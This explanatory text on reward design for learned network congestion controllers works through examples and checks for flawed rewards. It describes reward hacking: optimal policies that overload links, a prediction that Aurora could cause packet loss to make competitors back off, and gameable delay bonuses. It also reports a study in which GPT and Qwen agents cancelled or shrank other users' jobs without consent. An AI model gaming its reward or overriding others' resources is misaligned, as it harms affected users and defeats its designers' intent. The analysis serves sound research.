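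Ray, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* that speed tests still focus on peak throughput and often fail to show how responsive a connection is when it is busy. A designer who takes a proxy from a standard speed test may therefore end up with a reward that ignores responsiveness under load.

### Adding throughput and delay: Aurora's reward

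The obvious repair is to reward throughput and penalise delay as well as loss. Aurora's reward does this:

10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, delay is in seconds, and loss is the share of sent packets that the receiver does not acknowledge. One more packet per second adds 10 points to the reward, one more millisecond of delay subtracts 1, and one more percentage point of loss subtracts 20. An extra percentage point of loss therefore lowers the reward as much as a decrease in throughput of 2 packets per second or an increase in delay of 20 milliseconds.

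Whether this is a good rate depends on the link. Two packets per second is 2% of the capacity of a link that carries 100 packets per second, but only 0.2% of one that carries 1,000. Under the formula, 0.2% more throughput on the faster link makes up for an extra 1% loss, a trade that a user of that link would probably not accept.

The toy queue shows how much this matters. Take *K* = 10 and a delay of 50 milliseconds on top of the time in the queue. The load with the highest reward at each capacity is then:

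| Capacity (packets per second) | Best load | Packets lost | Throughput (packets per second) | Mean delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 4.1% | 83 | 94 ms | 658 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 8.6% | 181 | 77 ms | 1,559 |
| 500 | 1.16 | 17.1% | 481 | 63 ms | 4,399 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 24.4% | 982 | 57 ms | 9,276 |

On the slowest link, the formula favours a sender that leaves some capacity free, but on the fastest it favours one that overloads the link by 30% and loses a quarter of its packets. The 50 milliseconds don't affect this, because they subtract 50 points whatever the sender does.

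Comparing loads of 0.87 and 1.30 on both links shows where the change comes from. The higher load raises loss by about 20 percentage points, which subtracts 406 points from the reward on either link, and raises throughput by about 15% of capacity. On the 100-packet link, the extra throughput adds only 148 points and the longer queue subtracts another 31, so the reward falls by 289. On the 1,000-packet link, the extra throughput adds 1,481 points and the queue subtracts only 3, so the reward rises by 1,072. The links differ because the throughput term grows with capacity, while the loss term can never exceed 2,000.

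These numbers describe the formula in a toy model, not Aurora's measured behaviour. The toy sender transmits at random moments, which leaves gaps that extra packets can fill. If a lone sender spaced its packets evenly, it would lose none to congestion below a load of 1 and gain nothing by exceeding that load, so the best load would be 1 at every capacity.

Aurora also can't pick one load for slow links and another for fast ones in the way the table suggests, because its inputs leave out absolute speeds. If a policy had to use the same load on every toy link, with capacities spread evenly over Aurora's training range of 100 to 500 packets per second, the best load would be about 1.06, with 12% packet loss.

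Jay and colleagues scaled the weights for their training links, but they also tested Aurora on links of 1 to 128 megabits per second. The fastest of these carries more than 10,000 full-size packets per second. Aurora used nearly all the capacity on all of them, with far less delay than Cubic. The buffers in these tests held 1,000 packets, and constant overload would have kept them full, so the low delay is evidence that Aurora wasn't overloading the links. A team that retrained Aurora on fast links with the same weights would have less reason to be confident that it would avoid overload.

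### Normalised and multiplicative rewards

Designers can repair a formula like this in several ways. The next table gives the best load under each repair in the toy queue, again with *K* = 10 and 50 milliseconds of fixed delay.

| Reward | Best load at 100 packets per second | Best load at 1,000 packets per second |
|---|---|---|
| Minus loss | 0 | 0 |
| Aurora's formula | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Aurora's formula, with throughput as a share of capacity | 0.87 | 0.89 |
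| Multiplicative reward of Orca and Canopy, with example weights | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Highest throughput with loss of at most 1% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Aurora's formula with potential-based shaping | 0.87 | 1.30 |

Normalising throughput means dividing it by the link's capacity. If the first term of Aurora's reward becomes 1000 × throughput ÷ capacity, the reward on the 100-packet link stays the same, but the best load on the 1,000-packet link falls from 1.30 to 0.89. The delay term still makes the best loads on the two links differ slightly, because the same queue of packets clears ten times faster on the faster link.

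A controller that learns on live traffic has to estimate the link's capacity, and the estimate can create a new loophole. If the designer uses the highest throughput the sender has achieved so far as the estimate, a sender that stays at a tenth of capacity from the start appears to be using 100% of the link.

Rewarding the logarithm of throughput avoids the need to estimate the link's capacity. On any one link, it differs only by a constant from the logarithm of throughput as a share of capacity, so both favour the same load. Jay and colleagues mention that two hand-designed controllers, PCC-Vivace and Copa, use logarithms or exponents in their objectives, but chose the linear form for Aurora. Neither repair protects other senders, although the next section describes a data-centre reward with a fair equilibrium.

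Orca and another learned controller, Canopy, multiply their terms instead of adding them. As Chen and colleagues write it, the reward is

(*T* − *wL*)/*B* × *D*

where *T* is throughput, *L* is the rate of loss, *w* is the weight on loss and *B* is the maximum available bandwidth. The delay factor *D* is 1 as long as the round-trip time is at most *m* times the lowest one seen, where *m* is a margin that the designer chooses. Above that, *D* is *m* times the lowest round-trip time divided by the current one. If the margin is 1.25 and the lowest time is 50 milliseconds, delays up to 62.5 milliseconds cost nothing, and a delay of 125 milliseconds halves the reward.

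An idle sender now scores 0 however short the queue is, because the reward comes only from throughput and low delay only keeps it from being reduced. In the table above, *L* is the number of packets lost per second, *w* is 1 and *m* is 1.25. The best loads are 0.78 and 0.98, much closer together than under Aurora's formula. If *L* were instead the fraction of packets lost, *w* would have to grow with the capacity, or the loss penalty would have little effect on fast links, as in Aurora's formula.

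The product can reward delay. When *wL* exceeds *T*, the first factor is negative, so a longer delay raises the reward by bringing it closer to zero. With *w* = 1, this happens only when the sender loses more than half its packets. With *w* = 10, it happens in the toy queue at any load above 1. A designer could prevent it by setting the first factor to zero whenever it would be negative, but the reward would then no longer distinguish bad overload from worse overload.

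Controllers that share a reward formula can still behave differently. In Chen and colleagues' tests under normal conditions, Orca used 81% of the bandwidth with an average queueing delay of 4.3 milliseconds, while Canopy used 94% with a delay of 19.2 milliseconds. The two may use different weights, and Canopy's training includes a step that formally checks the policy's behaviour.

### Constraints instead of penalties

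With a penalty on loss, a large enough gain in throughput can always outweigh the loss. The designer can instead set a constraint, so that the sender maximises throughput but never loses more than 1% of packets. In the toy queue this gives a load of 0.71 at every capacity, because loss depends on the load and not on the link's speed. The designer no longer has to decide how much throughput justifies a given loss, but still has to choose a sensible limit.

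The limit has to suit the links. In the toy queue, a cap of 20 milliseconds on the mean time would hold the sender to half load on a link that carries 100 packets per second. At 1,000 packets per second the cap would have no effect, since ten packets take only about 10 milliseconds to clear. Some limits are impossible to meet. Aurora's training links lose up to 5% of packets at random, so on many of them no sending rate keeps loss below 1%, and the designer must decide what the controller should do then. Once a controller is within the limit, the limit doesn't reward any further improvement.

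There is little evidence from networks on how constraints compare with penalties. The closest example comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied the idea to an adversary, a program they trained to make congestion controllers perform badly by distorting the controllers' delay measurements.

At first, the adversary's reward was the negative of Orca and Canopy's reward. With this reward, it mainly increased the delay of Orca and Canopy, but it made BBR and Vegas use less of the link, which also shortened their queues. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the effect on BBR and Vegas was real damage or just a different balance between throughput and delay.

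They changed the goal to lowering bandwidth use alone, provided delay did not fall below its normal level. This made the results much easier to compare. At the stronger of two distortion levels, BBR's use of the link fell from 81% to 67%, while its delay rose slightly.

The delay condition was still a penalty. The adversary lost a fixed number of points whenever delay dropped below the threshold, so breaking the condition could still raise its total reward if it gained more points elsewhere. In the same test, Vegas's average delay fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.74 milliseconds. To enforce a limit more strictly, a designer can keep raising the penalty during training until the policy complies, or have separate code override any action that would break the limit.

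### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, for example a bonus for each step toward a goal. Such additions can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that never does. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state of the system a number. Whenever the system moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the training program adds

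γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The proof is short. Over three steps, the discounted additions are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

because everything in the middle cancels. Over more steps the final term shrinks toward zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) draws the conclusion: the total changes by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy that starts from the same state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

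Reward shaping can make learning easier when penalties arrive late. In the two-sender example, B's higher rate caused no loss for six seconds. If the shaping potential is minus the queue length, which the simulator can supply, each interval in which the queue grows immediately lowers the reward, so the penalty begins before any packets are lost.

The guarantee also means that shaping can only speed up learning, not correct a wrong objective. If the reward is minus the packet loss, sending nothing remains the best policy whatever potential the designer adds, and the best loads under Aurora's formula are still 0.87 and 1.30.

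The theorem can also be used to check other additions to a reward. Ng and colleagues showed that any other bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some system, and they traced several known failures to such bonuses. Xing and Shahzad's reward, described earlier, includes a bonus of this kind for falling delay.

A simplified version of the reward gives +1 when delay falls and −1 when it rises. If delay jumps from 20 to 100 milliseconds in one step and then falls by 20 in each of the next four, the controller collects +3. If the reward is instead the undiscounted change in a potential equal to minus the delay, the jump gives −80 and the four falls give +80, so the total is zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual steps around such a loop may still bring positive rewards.

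The potentials don't fully cancel when a training episode ends after a fixed number of steps, because the final term remains and depends on the state the policy has reached. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every final state. With γ = 0.99 and 400 intervals per episode, that term is only 1.8% of the final potential, but it would be 61% after 50 intervals.

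## Side effects on traffic the reward does not count

The formulas in the last table count only the sender's own packets, so on a shared link a sender's reward can rise while everyone else's service gets worse.

Take senders A and B again, on the link that carries 300 packets per second, but with the 6-packet buffer, so that delay hardly matters. When B raises its rate from 120 to 250, the scores under Aurora's formula change like this:

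| Term | Change for B | Change for A |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | +675 | −375 |
| Delay | −20 | −20 |
| Loss | −500 | −500 |
| Total | +155 | −895 |

B's training uses only B's column. In this case B would score higher still by stopping at 150, which fills the link and costs A nothing. But that depends on how fast A sends. If A sends *a* packets per second and doesn't slow down, B sends *b*, and the link's capacity is *C*, then B's reward on the overloaded link is

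10*Cb*/(*a* + *b*) − 2000 × (1 − *C*/(*a* + *b*))

minus a fixed amount for the delay of a full buffer. This rises with *b* whenever *a* is above 200, whatever the capacity. So if the buffer is small and B's competitors keep sending well over 200 packets per second in total (2.4 megabits per second), B scores best by sending as fast as it can.

### Four kinds of harm to other traffic

In the table, B takes capacity from A because a queue that serves packets in order of arrival gives more of the link to whichever sender sends more. If A slows down when it loses packets, as Cubic does, B's share grows further.

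A sender can also lengthen a queue that others share, as happened on a large scale with bufferbloat. If ten equal senders use a link and one adds 10 milliseconds to the queue, all ten wait 10 milliseconds longer, but that sender's reward includes only its own delay, a tenth of the total harm. A delay term in the reward therefore restrains the sender too little.

A controller that chooses routes can move congestion somewhere nobody measures, much as a simulated traffic controller, discussed below, blocks an on-ramp to keep a highway clear. Suppose it splits 420 packets per second between two paths, and its reward penalises losses and queues only on path 1. Path 1 can carry 300 packets per second. Path 2 can carry 250 and already has 150 from other users. If the controller sends 320 to path 1 and 100 to path 2, path 1 drops 20 per second and path 2 drops none. If it moves another 50 to path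 2, path 1 drops nothing and its queue disappears, but path 2 now drops 50, so the reward improves even though total loss has more than doubled.

Finally, a controller can change which traffic is measured. Suppose 60 calls on good connections average 4.5 out of 5 for quality and 40 calls on weak connections average 2.5, so the overall average is 3.7. If the controller neglects the weak connections until half of those callers hang up, and the remaining 20 still average 2.5, the overall average rises to 4.0 although no call has improved. Counting each abandoned call as zero would instead give an average of 3.2.

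### Causing loss on purpose

TCP Cubic slows down when it loses packets, so a competitor can gain capacity by making it lose some. When Jay and colleagues introduced Aurora, they warned that if it trained in competition with TCP, it "might learn to occasionally cause packet loss" to make TCP back off.

Aurora's reward formula makes this plausible. It subtracts 400 points for one interval with 20% loss. If Cubic then backs off and lets the sender deliver 10 more packets per second, the reward rises by 100 points per interval, which makes up for the 400 points within five intervals, even with discounting.

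The warning was a prediction, since Aurora trained with no competitor. Later tests found learned senders that take most of a link from Cubic. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, ran several senders against Cubic on a 100-megabit link. Aurora and the hand-written BBR got roughly 10 to 60 times Cubic's throughput. Mazilu and colleagues found that one Orca flow got nearly 100 times the throughput of the average Cubic flow when the buffer held only a fifth as much data as the path holds in transit.

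Neither result requires deliberate sabotage. A buffer that small overflows often, and Cubic slows down each time while Orca keeps sending. The newest version of BBR, which was not trained, also dominated Cubic in small buffers. But when the buffer was four times the path's bandwidth-delay product, an Orca flow that started after Cubic got almost no bandwidth.

These tests don't settle whether Jay and colleagues were right. Liao and colleagues point out that earlier learned controllers were trained in environments built for a single flow. A direct test would train one copy of a sender against Cubic and another against a competitor that ignores loss. If bursts of loss appeared only in the copy trained against Cubic, that would be good evidence for the prediction.

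### How evenly learned senders share a link

Researchers usually measure sharing with Jain's index. For *n* flows with throughputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

*J* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²))

and runs from 1/*n*, when one flow has everything, to 1. High values can be misleading: if one of two flows gets twice as much as the other, the index is still 0.9.

Studies disagree about whether Aurora shares a link fairly. On an 80-megabit link with a large buffer, Liao and colleagues found that one Aurora flow left the others no bandwidth. Mbrice and Liu gave one copy of Aurora a head start of 50 intervals over another and measured an average fairness index of 0.90 over 50 episodes, with a minimum of 0.67. They suspect that training with up to 5% random loss made their copies cautious and that the unfair Aurora had trained with less, but Jay and colleagues trained the original on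 the same range of losses. Link speed seems a more likely reason, because Mbrice and Liu's two copies carried only about 3.5 megabits per second in total, which is within Aurora's training range.

When the same copy of Aurora shared a link with Cubic, Aurora got 3.03 megabits per second and Cubic got 0.32, a ratio of 9.5. That ratio overstates the harm to Cubic, which on average lost 24% of the throughput it had when alone on the same link. Cubic must therefore have done badly even without a competitor, probably because of random loss.

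When Mazilu and colleagues ran two Orca flows with a buffer of about one bandwidth-delay product, one flow consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. Orca's designers had expected it to share bandwidth fairly, partly because its reward combines throughput with delay.

An obvious fix is to penalise a sender for exceeding its fair share. Mbrice and Liu subtracted λ × (throughput − *Ĉ*/*N*) from the reward whenever throughput was above *Ĉ*/*N*, where *Ĉ* is the estimated capacity and *N* the number of flows. They ran the modified sender against an ordinary Aurora. The index rose from 0.81 at λ = 0.5 to 0.88 at λ = 2, but fell to 0.64 at λ = 5, where the penalised sender took 3.1 megabits per second and the ordinary one got 0.4. They suggest that the strong penalty trained the sender to take capacity before its competitor arrived. They did only one training run per setting,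 so the result could also be due to chance.

None of these settings beat the 0.90 of two unmodified copies, possibly because the formula estimates capacity from the sender's own rate. When no packets are lost, the estimate equals that rate, so with two flows the penalty is λ times half the sender's own throughput, whatever the other flow receives.

Raising the weight on packet loss from 2,000 to 8,000 reduced the harm to Cubic. The ratio fell from 9.5 to 5.2, and Cubic's average throughput loss fell from 24% to 12%. The fairness penalty with λ = 2 instead increased the ratio to 13.

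### Training senders together

A sender that trains alone never competes for a link, whatever its reward. Emara, Wang and colleagues (2022) left fairness out of the reward for their sender, Pareto, and changed its training instead. Pareto learns first on fixed links, then on links whose capacity varies, and finally on links that two copies share. After each 30-second episode, the copies pool their observations, actions and rewards, and one program uses them to update a single policy.

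The policy therefore learns from both sides of each collision. When delay rises, the sender probably caused it if it had just sped up, and another sender probably did if it was holding steady.

On a 50-megabit link, two copies each settled at about 22 megabits per second. With two to five flows, Pareto's average index was 7% higher than Cubic's, and 14% higher after further training on live connections. The size of its lead over Aurora is unclear, because Emara and colleagues give 19% in their results and 129% in their conclusion.

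Liao and colleagues changed the reward as well. Their sender, Astraea, trains with two to five flows on a link, and every flow receives the same reward:

*R* = *c*₀ × throughput − *c*₁ × delay − *c*₂ × loss − *c*₃ × unfairness − *c*₄ × instability

Throughput here is the total for all flows as a share of capacity. Delay and loss are based on averages across flows, and instability measures how much each flow's throughput varies over time. Unfairness is the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by their total. Liao and colleagues chose this measure over Jain's index because the index hardly changes once shares are nearly equal. Moving from a 60–40 split to 55–45 raises the index only from 0.96 to 0.99 but halves the unfairness term from 0.1 to 0.05.

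The trained policy uses only its own sender's measurements, but it can still share a link fairly because it learned to tolerate more delay when its flow has a small share than when it has a large one. Competing flows wait in the same queue, so at a given delay those with small shares speed up and those with large shares slow down. When three flows joined a 100-megabit link 40 seconds apart, the average fairness index was 0.991.

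Mazilu and colleagues confirmed much of this, with reservations. The released code set up fair queuing, in which the link itself serves the flows equally, and this may have made the published results look better. Without it, Astraea flows still shared the link very well with each other within the training range, but less evenly when both had round trips of 160 to 200 milliseconds, beyond that range. Astraea also didn't share fairly with Cubic. In deep buffers, it backed off as Cubic filled the queue, until Cubic had almost the whole link.

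### A data-centre reward with a fair equilibrium

Astraea's training program needs the throughput of every flow. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, designed a reward that each sender can compute from its own measurements:

*r* = −(target − (RTT / base RTT) × √rate)²

RTT is the round-trip time, base RTT is its value on an empty network, and the target is a constant that all flows share. The ratio of RTT to base RTT, called RTT inflation, indicates how congested the path is. Aurora's formula always gives more points for more throughput, but this one has a single best rate for each level of congestion.

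The proof that the equilibrium is fair assumes that all flows through a congested link see the same inflation. This is reasonable in a data centre, where packets spend far longer in a full queue than travelling. There are three cases:

1. If inflation × √rate is above the target, the flow can raise its reward by slowing down, so this is not an equilibrium.
2. If every flow is exactly on target, then √rate = target / inflation. The right-hand side is the same for all flows, so their rates are equal.
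3. If flows are below the target, they speed up. They can stay below it only by all sending at full speed without causing much congestion, and then their rates are equal too.

For example, suppose two flows use 80% and 20% of a link, with an inflation of 2 and a target of 1.41. The larger flow slows down because its value, 2 × √0.8 = 1.79, is above the target. The smaller flow's value is 2 × √0.2 = 0.89, so it speeds up. At 50% each, both flows are on target.

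The assumption would fail on the open Internet. A queuing delay of 20 milliseconds triples the round-trip time on a 10-millisecond path but adds only 20% on a 100-millisecond path. At equilibrium, the flow on the longer path would get 6.25 times the rate of the flow on the shorter one. The flows must also use the same target, because a flow with twice the target would get four times the rate.

Even a fair equilibrium is useful only if the trained policy gets close to it. Tessler and colleagues trained with 2, 4 and 8 flows, then tested with many more in simulation:

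| Flows | Slowest flow's rate as a share of the fastest's | Queueing delay (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95% | 8 |
| 1,024 | 70% | 15 |
| 4,096 | 44% | 26 |
| 8,192 | 29% | 42 |

Some growth in delay follows from the formula, because with *N* equal flows the equilibrium inflation is the target times √*N*. But fairness should have stayed at 100%. Of the six other methods tested, only DCQCN, a hand-written controller, handled 8,192 flows without long periods of packet loss. It was also fairer, at 64%.

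### Agents that each serve one user

Language-model agents can compete for shared resources too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two arrangements across 77 scenarios in four settings: a team of agents that each serve one user, and a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score was the total value of the finished jobs as a share of the highest achievable value.

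With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams whose agents could message each other scored 30%, and teams that couldn't communicate scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so rewarding the group's total could encourage behaviour that individual users would object to.

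In another setting, a fully booked clinic, the score counts a side effect. An episode succeeds only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the patient who loses a slot gets a new one. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 71% of the time and the coordinator 84%. Stricter booking instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95%.

Paliskara and colleagues prompted these agents but did not train each one to maximise its own user's results. The study is therefore weak evidence about what selfish training would do, but it suggests that separate agents can fail each other's users even without such training.

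### General penalties for side effects

A fairness term helps only with harms the designer has thought of. Researchers have also tried to penalise side effects in general, without listing each one.

One such penalty uses reachability, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines as the highest expected value of γ^*N* that any policy can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With γ = 1, this is the best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the actual state with a baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and penalises the agent for every state that is harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because every state with the vase intact becomes unreachable.

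Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing.

In small grid worlds, agents with these penalties learned to finish a task while avoiding needless damage, for example by taking a longer route instead of pushing a box permanently into a corner. Their behavior depended strongly on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may stop other people from changing anything. If it is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise version avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step.

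It is not obvious what counts as doing nothing for a sender. If the baseline is silence, all useful traffic counts as a change, and a strong penalty makes the sender stay idle, as in the previous section. If the baseline is the current rate, a sender that already has most of the link is not penalised for keeping it. Attainable utility preservation can also block improvements, because it penalises both gains and losses in what the agent could do.

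Reachability can also miss temporary harm. In the original two-sender example, if B stops sending, the 600-packet queue empties in four seconds. With γ = 1, the network's earlier states are all still reachable, so B receives no penalty, however many packets A has lost.

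## Checking a reward before training

A designer can find many of a reward's faults before training anything. A reward is a formula, so anyone can apply it to a run, which is a real or invented record of what a controller did and what followed. Training a policy and watching it takes more work and can mislead, because a policy may behave well under a bad reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that carries over to routing. Suppose people rank three routes A, B, C from best to worst, while the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained controller takes route A and looks fine, but if A fails, it will switch to C, the worst route.

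### Comparing a few hand-written runs

The easiest check is to take two runs that almost everyone would rank the same way, compute the total reward of each, and see whether the totals give the same ranking. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could compute both totals for nine published driving rewards, and seven gave the car that crashed a higher total.

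This happens easily when a reward increases with progress. If a car gets one point per metre and loses 100 points for a crash, driving 500 metres and then crashing scores 400 points, which is more than it would get by staying parked. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, although nearly all of these projects trained with it. Including it would probably favour the crash even more, because the penalty comes last.

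Passing this test is not enough, because a reward can rank a certain crash below parking and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues added a third run, a successful trip, and solved for the probability *p* at which driving and parking score the same:

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

where *G* is the total reward of a run. They converted *p* into kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, by their rough estimate. The strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver has. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

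The same calculation works for a sender. In the two-sender example with the 600-packet buffer and an added fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, B might have to choose between 120 and 250 packets per second without knowing whether A is active. Under Aurora's formula, the lower rate earns 1,150 points per interval whether or not A is sending. The higher rate earns 2,450 if A is silent, and −675 if A is sending and the buffer has filled. The higher rate therefore has the better average score as long as A is sending less than 42% of the time. A designer can ask callers whether they would accept the two-second queue and 25% loss it causes that often.

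One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would teach an untrained policy never to drive, since its early attempts nearly always end in a crash. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

Their other checks are questions to ask about the formula and how it came about:

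| Question | Example from driving | Example for a sender |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a method instead of a result? | A penalty for changing lanes, even to avoid a pedestrian | A bonus for slowing down after every lost packet, even if the loss is random |
| Does it have a loophole? | A racing car that hugs the middle of the track because the reward pays for it | A bonus whenever delay falls |
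| Does it leave out something people care about? | Passengers' comfort | Other senders' losses |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Penalties for both collisions and repair costs | Penalties for both delay and queue length |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All eight teams that described their process | Changing the weights until one algorithm learns |
| Is the description complete? | Only 1 of 10 papers gave the reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step in full | Leaving out the length of a monitor interval |

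Knox and colleagues treat a failure on either of the first two questions as a fault in the reward, and a failure on any of the others as a warning. At least 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed had the first fault, because they rewarded a method for reaching the goal.

A designer can also test a reward by trying to script bad behavior that scores well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for two standard rewards meant to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk and to crawl. Hand-scripted policies scored about as well as the best trained ones by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

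### Turning the ranking into a score

With more than a few runs, a designer needs a way to summarise how often the reward and people agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, the total reward gives a second ranking, and the coefficient compares the two pair by pair:

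σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀))

Here *P* is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose callers rank four senders in the order 0.9, 0.5, 1.2 and 0, by load. The table applies three rewards to them, using the toy queue with room for 10 packets and 50 milliseconds of fixed delay:

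| Load, best first | Minus loss | Aurora's formula at 100 packets per second | Aurora's formula at 1,000 packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.051 | 657 | 8,387 |
| 0.5 | −0.0005 | 429 | 4,945 |
| 1.2 | −0.193 | 464 | 9,247 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
| Score | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Minus loss ranks 0.9 and 0.5 above 1.2, as the callers do. It reverses the callers' order on the other four pairs, so the score is (2 − 4)/√(6 × 6) = −1/3. Aurora's formula gets one pair wrong on the slow link and two on the fast one, where it ranks the overloaded sender first.

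The score also depends on the model used for the runs. With evenly spaced packets, the senders at 0.9, 0.5 and 0 would lose nothing, so they would tie under minus loss. With two agreements, one disagreement and three ties, the score rises to 1/√(6 × 3), or 0.24, even though the reward is the same for a good call and for silence.

Another weakness is that the score weights every pair equally. Muslimani and colleagues work through a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. That is the only one of the six pairs the reward gets wrong, so it scores 0.67, the same as Aurora's formula on the slow link. Few people would consider ranking a 10% chance of crashing above parking to be as minor as swapping second and third place among senders. A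 designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

The runs being compared should start under the same conditions. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if they do, potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged, at least for runs that never end. If one run starts with a full queue and another with an empty one, a harmless shaping term can reverse their ranking.

They also recommend ranking runs that differ in kind. They took their runs from agents partly trained on various rewards, but recordings of people or of existing controllers would also work. In their test problem, scores from 12 such runs correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

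That problem, called Hungry-Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose repeatedly between two ready-made rewards. When they saw only the formulas, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. The figure was 93% when they also saw the score, and 95% when they saw both the score and a chart of the rankings.

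This is decent evidence that people read reward formulas badly, but the test conditions favored the score. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human mistakes. The practitioners chose between rewards and didn't have to write one. They took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include ranking the runs.

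A follow-up removed some of these limits. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared pairs of video clips by eye. All 11 practitioners could see each clip's total reward, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.042), and tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

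### Learning the reward from rankings

If a program can compute the score, it can also search for weights that raise it. The exact score is awkward for this, because it stays flat until a pair changes order and then jumps. Muslimani and colleagues smooth it by replacing the +1 or −1 for each pair with

*y* × tanh(α × (*G*₁ − *G*₂))

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the total rewards of the two runs, *y* is 1 if the person chose the first and −1 if the second, and α sets how sharp the curve is. The curve levels off at both ends, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little influence on the weights. This is useful if the person made a mistake. It is a drawback if the pair is a crash that the reward wrongly places above parking.

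On three standard control tasks, this method showed no statistically significant improvement over the usual one. Its spacecraft landed on the pad 70% of the time, while agents trained on the task's own reward always landed there. It did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where it learned from pairs of runs ranked by lap time. Its agents averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the usual method and 276 for the existing reward.

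The runs can be imaginary. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use language models to list the quantities that matter, then draw random totals for each and ask which of two imagined outcomes is better. For a video call, the choice might be between 1% packet loss with 300 milliseconds of delay and 4% packet loss with 80 milliseconds. Some imagined outcomes are physically impossible, but the answers still show how to weigh one quantity against another. On simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, the learned rewards matched the intended rankings better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. The language model often did no better with an extremely detailed description of the goal than with none.

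A team that fits a reward to one set of rankings needs to check it against a new set, because the reward was fitted to agree with the first.

### Finding the reward's own optimum

Hand-written runs test the reward only on behaviour the designer has imagined. In a toy model, a computer can search for the behaviour that scores best, and the designer can then judge whether anyone would want it. In the queue model, the best-scoring behaviour under minus loss was to send nothing. Under Aurora's formula, on a fast link, it was to overload the link by 30%.

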